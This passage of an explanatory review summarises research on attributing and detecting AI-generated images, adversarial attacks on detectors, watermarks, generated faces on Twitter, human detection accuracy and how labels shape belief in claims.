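Damm and colleagues tested PRADA on eight class-to-image and four text-to-image models. On the class-to-image models, the average AUROC was 93.7%, and PRADA attributed 88.0% of images correctly. On the text-to-image models, these figures were 99.4% and 96.3%. Most misattributions were among three class-to-image models, two of them versions of the same generator. Using the true prompts instead of machine-written captions raised the AUROC on the text-to-image models to 99.99%, so better captions could still improve results.

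PRADA is not clearly the best choice for detection alone. Four existing detectors scored higher on the class-to-image models, the best with 99.7%, and one scored higher on the text-to-image models, with 99.8%. These detectors don't need the generator, but they only separate real images from fake ones. PRADA's main advantage is that it also identifies the source, using a calculation that people can inspect.

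Damm and colleagues also adapted AEROBLADE to the autoregressive models, which have autoencoders of their own. Its AUROC averaged 82.0% on class-to-image models and 94.4% on text-to-image models. Results for individual models ranged from over 99% on several versions of LlamaGen to just under 49%, no better than guessing, on both versions of a generator called RAR. Because the test used autoregressive models, it doesn't show how well the original method works on newer diffusion models.

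PRADA's main limitation is that it needs the candidate model's probabilities. Researchers can compute these for a model they can download, but only the company can compute them for a closed commercial model, unless it grants access. Checking an image against each candidate also takes as much computation as generating an image. Adding candidates may cause more errors, since one model that wrongly gives a photograph a high score is enough for a false alarm. Cropping and noise quickly reduced detection on class-to-image models, but much less on text-to-image models.

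*Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023), by Mike Laszkiewicz, Ricker, Johannes Lederer and Fischer, presents an earlier method for the narrower task of checking whether one particular GAN or diffusion model made a picture. It treats this as anomaly detection. The method assumes that the model made the picture and works backwards through the model's last layer to find the values that would have produced it. If these values look unusual for the model, the picture probably came from elsewhere. Working back through one layer is a lasso problem, a form of regression that favours solutions with many zeros, and here it has a single best solution that a computer can find efficiently. This method also requires access to the model but doesn't need a list of rival candidates, so it suits a company that only wants to know whether its own generator made the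 picture.

### How far detectors fall under attack

Most of the figures so far come from images that nobody had altered to fool a detector. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four leading detectors on adversarial examples, which are altered for that purpose. The detectors' average AUROC fell from 87.5% on unaltered images to about 0% under the strongest attack, even though the attack used no knowledge of the detector under test. A score of 0% is worse than guessing, because it means the detectors ranked practically every fake as more genuine than every real photograph. This was possible because the researchers had altered both the fakes and the real photographs.

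Detection also worsens without an attacker, though by less. Processing typical of social media reduced the average AUROC to 80.1%, and severe loss of quality reduced it to 66.6%. Hive, a commercial detector, scored 98.9% on unaltered images, much better than the academic detectors, but fell to 76.6% under attack. Hive was tested on only 200 images, but the company confirmed the result.

Mavali and colleagues also tried to defend one detector by replacing the part that extracts features from the image with a version trained to ignore small changes. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.1% to 72.2% under the strongest attack, but fell from 91.4% to 84.4% on unaltered images.

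Other developers can run a similar check with RAID, a ready-made dataset of 216,000 adversarial images that Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built from both real and generated pictures. The researchers then tested five recent detectors that they hadn't used to build the dataset. At the middle of three attack strengths, the detectors lost between 20.0% and 81.1% of their AUROC, with one falling from 0.93 to 0.34. The changes to the images at this strength are measurable, and the researchers don't call them invisible, so this was a demanding test rather than the subtlest possible attack. A detector that fails on RAID is clearly weak, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

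Even without attackers, detection has a theoretical limit. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, consider a collection in which a share π_r of the images is real and a share π_f is generated. If p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of an image x among real and generated images, the best possible detector has the accuracy

∫ max{π_r p(x), π_f q(x)} dx.

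For a perfect generator, q equals p, and the formula reduces to the larger of the two shares. If 70% of the images are real, no detector can do better than labelling every image "real", which is correct 70% of the time.

The proof doesn't establish how close today's generators are to that point. In experiments on 19 sets of very small images, Aczel and colleagues found that a large enough detector still recognised the output of a diffusion model almost perfectly in most sets. Detection was hardest for the simplest images, which the generator had learned nearly without error. Detection became easier as the resolution of a set of medical scans rose from 32 to 128 pixels a side. The experiments didn't use the newest commercial generators, so the results show where flaws tend to remain but can't be used to predict how long they will last.

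### Watermarks as a defence

A watermark avoids this limit because the generator's operator deliberately makes its images different from real ones, in a way that only the holder of a secret key can recognise. *ClusterMark* (2025), the group's watermark for autoregressive generators, adapts an idea from text watermarks. The key marks some of the available tokens as favoured, and the generator becomes slightly more likely to choose them. To check an image, the operator converts it back into tokens and counts the favoured ones.

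If half of all tokens are favoured, a 256-token image without the watermark should contain about 128 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 8. A count of 180 is 6.5 standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten billion images.

Compressing or blurring an image can change the count of favoured tokens, because a slightly altered image may convert back into different tokens. ClusterMark therefore groups similar-looking tokens into clusters and favours whole clusters instead of single tokens. If an alteration replaces a token with a similar one, the new token usually belongs to the same cluster, so the count stays the same.

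Mavali and colleagues point out that watermarks depend on cooperation. People who want to deceive others can choose a generator that doesn't add one. The group also found in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) that some watermarks can be forged, so a watermark doesn't prove where an image came from. Researchers are working on countermeasures, such as the one in *SemBind* (2026), which ties a diffusion model's watermark to what the image shows.

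## How often people meet generated media, recognise it and trust its labels

Tests of image detectors often use about as many fakes as real pictures. Fakes are much rarer on a social network, so even a detector that seldom raises a false alarm may flag mostly real pictures. Suppose 500 of 1 million profile pictures are generated, and a detector finds all 500 but also flags 0.1% of the real ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one in three flagged pictures would be generated. If half of the million were fakes, 99.9% of the flagged pictures would be generated.

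### Generated faces on Twitter

To measure how common generated profile pictures were on Twitter, Ricker and colleagues collected 14,989,385 pictures between 7 and 15 March 2023 from accounts that appeared in a random 1% sample of public tweets. They searched only for faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows a new StyleGAN2 portrait at every reload. Reports on fake accounts suggested that most generated profile pictures came from there.

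First, a fast face detector removed the 57% of pictures without a sufficiently large face. A neural network then scored the rest. Existing networks were unsuitable because Twitter alters pictures when users upload them. One had an AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real picture) of 94.7% on the original files, but only 72.8% after Twitter had processed them. Ricker and colleagues therefore uploaded 10,000 fake and 10,000 real portraits, downloaded them again and trained their own network on most of them. They added pictures from accounts with very many followers, which are unlikely to use a fake face. The new network's AUROC was 99.98%.

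They still needed a strict threshold. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures from a random tenth of the collection and inspected them by hand. They had some help from StyleGAN2, which can usually reproduce its own faces more closely than photographs of real people. They judged 725 pictures to be fake and 185 to be real, and couldn't decide on 90. They used half of the decided cases to set the threshold and the other half to test it. In the test, the network missed about 3% of the fakes, and 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real.

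The network flagged 7,723 of the about 15 million pictures in the full collection, or 0.052%. If 1.4% of these flags are mistakes, it raised roughly 110 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 15,000. The 1.4% leaves out the 90 undecided cases, so the true share of mistakes may be somewhat higher.

*Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) used a weaker method, which relies on StyleGAN2 putting the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every portrait. Some real portraits also match this pattern, and 86% of the pictures the method flagged were real, so someone had to check each one by hand. The study estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used AI-generated faces.

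More than half of the accounts that Ricker and colleagues found were created in 2023, making them less than three months old, compared with 6% of other accounts. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of all the accounts they had found, but only 5% of a comparison group. The researchers used a neural network to group the accounts' tweets by meaning, then read through the groups. One cluster of 1,579 accounts posted strings of unrelated English words with a link and the same Chinese hashtag. All but three were created in the same five days in February 2023, and about 95% had exactly 106 followers. Other accounts advertised cryptocurrency giveaways, pornography or escort services. The researchers also checked 1,000 accounts still active in early 2024. Of these, 36% took part in political debate and 33% posted about finance, mostly cryptocurrencies.

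That cluster makes up a fifth of all the fakes, so the estimate depends partly on which week the researchers chose. Without it, the share would be about 0.041%. The count also leaves out faces from other generators, so the estimate applies only to one kind of fake in March 2023. Twitter has since restricted access to its data, which makes the study hard to repeat.

### How well people can tell

When detectors miss a fake, people have to judge it for themselves. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can do this. The study used machine learning only to generate the fakes, and the rest is survey design and statistics. The faces came from StyleGAN2, the news articles from GPT-3, an early large language model, and the speech from text-to-speech models trained for each language.

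In the summer of 2022, the researchers surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. They kept 2,609 after removing those who took an unusually short or long time or gave every item the same rating. Each participant judged only one medium, rating items on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Half of the items were generated, so guessing would give 50% correct answers, but participants didn't know the proportion.

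| Medium | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Accuracy on images fell below 50% because the generated faces looked more human than the real ones to many participants. Americans called 78% of the generated faces human, compared with 74% of the photographs. Participants did clearly better than guessing only on German audio, and Frank and colleagues suspect that those recordings sounded more robotic.

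Personal traits mostly affected which mistakes people made. Participants with more general trust in others judged more items to be human-made, so they recognised more of the real ones and fewer of the fakes. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did the opposite. Participants more familiar with deepfakes were better at recognising fake images and texts but worse at recognising real ones, and for audio the pattern was reversed. The evidence on political values is unclear. In their results, Frank and colleagues link materialist values, which they associate with conservatism, to better recognition of fake faces, but in their discussion they write that these participants did worse.

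Age and education made little difference to accuracy, except for German audio, where it fell from about 69% in the youngest group to 51% in the oldest. Frank and colleagues infer that such differences matter only while a fake still has noticeable flaws.

A later study fits that explanation. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, two image generators available in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%, far above guessing. Age mattered again, with accuracy falling by about six percentage points per decade of age among people using phones and about two among people using computers.

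So newer generators have not always made images harder to recognise. But other studies found much lower accuracy. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that players of an online quiz were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements. Pavão (2025) found 54% accuracy in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images from the generator Midjourney, whereas many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had noticed a painting-like look. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best AI models are now better than people at this task.

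For voices and video, measuring accuracy only on fakes can mislead, because a suspicious person will also call many real recordings fake. Comparing how often people label fake and real recordings "generated" is more useful. If the two rates are equal, people can't tell fakes from real recordings.

Four recent studies allow this comparison. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played 300 listeners real voices and clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers judged videos made in several ways. *DF26* (2026) includes clips that the generator LTX 2.3 built from the first frame of a real video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged crisis videos and could also answer "uncertain".

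| Material | Fakes called generated | Real recordings called generated |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Crisis videos (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*) | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| Video from a text prompt (*Synthetic Realities*) | 43% | 36% |
| Video from a still image (*Synthetic Realities*) | 79% | 36% |
| Video from a still image, LTX 2.3 (*DF26*) | 25.2% | 24.0% |

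Viewers could not tell the LTX 2.3 clips from real footage, although videos made from a still image were the easiest to spot in *Synthetic Realities*. The generator evidently matters more than the technique. A cloned voice can also pass for a particular person's. When Barrington and colleagues played a real voice followed by its clone, listeners took them for the same speaker about 80% of the time. These listeners didn't know the speakers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that a friend or partner might be harder to fool.

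The 2022 text result is the most dated, since GPT-3 is several generations old. But people's accuracy was already close to chance, so better generated text could lower it only slightly.

### What labels do to belief

Labels could spare people from guessing whether an image is generated. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used social science methods, first to ask people what they wanted from labels on generated images and then to measure how labels affected their beliefs. The researchers took their images from posts on fact-checking sites and used no detector to label them.

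They began with five online focus groups, which had 18 participants in total from the EU and the United States. Many participants liked the idea of labels, especially for protecting older relatives, and most wanted a label on every generated image. They were less happy with the methods for labelling images. They trusted self-disclosure least, because people can lie, and many preferred metadata, information about an image's origin that the generator stores in the file. Some were surprised to learn that a screenshot removes it. Half also worried that platforms would abuse their power over labels.

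The experiment followed in April 2025 with 1,354 people, again from the EU and the United States. Each saw 24 posts that combined an image with a claim, and had to decide whether the claim was true. Half of the images were generated and half were made by people, and in each half six claims were true and six false. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every generated image, and one saw labels of which a third were wrong or missing. Compared with the group without labels, the two other groups together judged the claims as follows:

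- They rejected false claims with generated images more often. Participants judged 84.9% of these posts correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
- They believed true claims with generated images less often.
- They believed false claims with human-made images more often, although those images mostly had no label.
- They judged true claims with human-made images about the same.

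Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treated a label on an image as a sign that the accompanying claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. But a label describes only the image's origin, and a false claim can appear with a genuine photograph.

To check whether labels helped people separate truth from falsehood, the researchers computed a sensitivity

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

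where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims the person believes, and z is the same conversion as Φ⁻¹ in the formula for the certified radius. Someone who believes 50% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a d′ of about 0.52. If this person becomes more suspicious of everything and believes only 40% and 22%, d′ is still about 0.52. In the experiment it fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but there was certainly no sign of the improvement that labels are meant to bring.

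About 76% of the participants nevertheless wanted the labels on real platforms, while 13.5% did not. Many also doubted the labels, and 67% of those who had seen only correct ones believed that some generated images had lacked a label.

The artificial setting could have affected the results. Participants knew they were looking for false claims, and half of the claims were false, probably far more than in an ordinary feed. The researchers also had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with generated images. The participants came from an online panel and don't represent the general population.

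The effect on unlabelled falsehoods most needs replicating, because Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi did not find it in their 2024 study of news headlines. They found that labels lowered trust in the labelled headlines, even those that were true or written by people, but did not make unlabelled ones more believable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may work differently on images and text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of British adults, also found that labels made a text seem less accurate but had few wider effects. There is therefore better evidence that labels reduce trust in labelled content than that they increase trust in unlabelled content.

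Lawmakers have made labels compulsory in many cases. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, as of early 2026 the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act require large platforms and generator providers to disclose generated content, and China has its own labelling rules. The Trump administration has revoked most of the comparable American measures. The AI Act often requires labels only for contentious content, although most focus group participants wanted them on everything. Most large platforms rely on uploaders to disclose generated content, the method participants trusted least, and some also read metadata.

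Many generated images will therefore carry no label, and people who take a missing label as a sign of truth will be easier to deceive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that a label indicates an image's origin, not whether the claim beside it is true. They also suggest marking authentic material, as YouTube does with the note "Captured with a camera" when a video's metadata confirms that origin.
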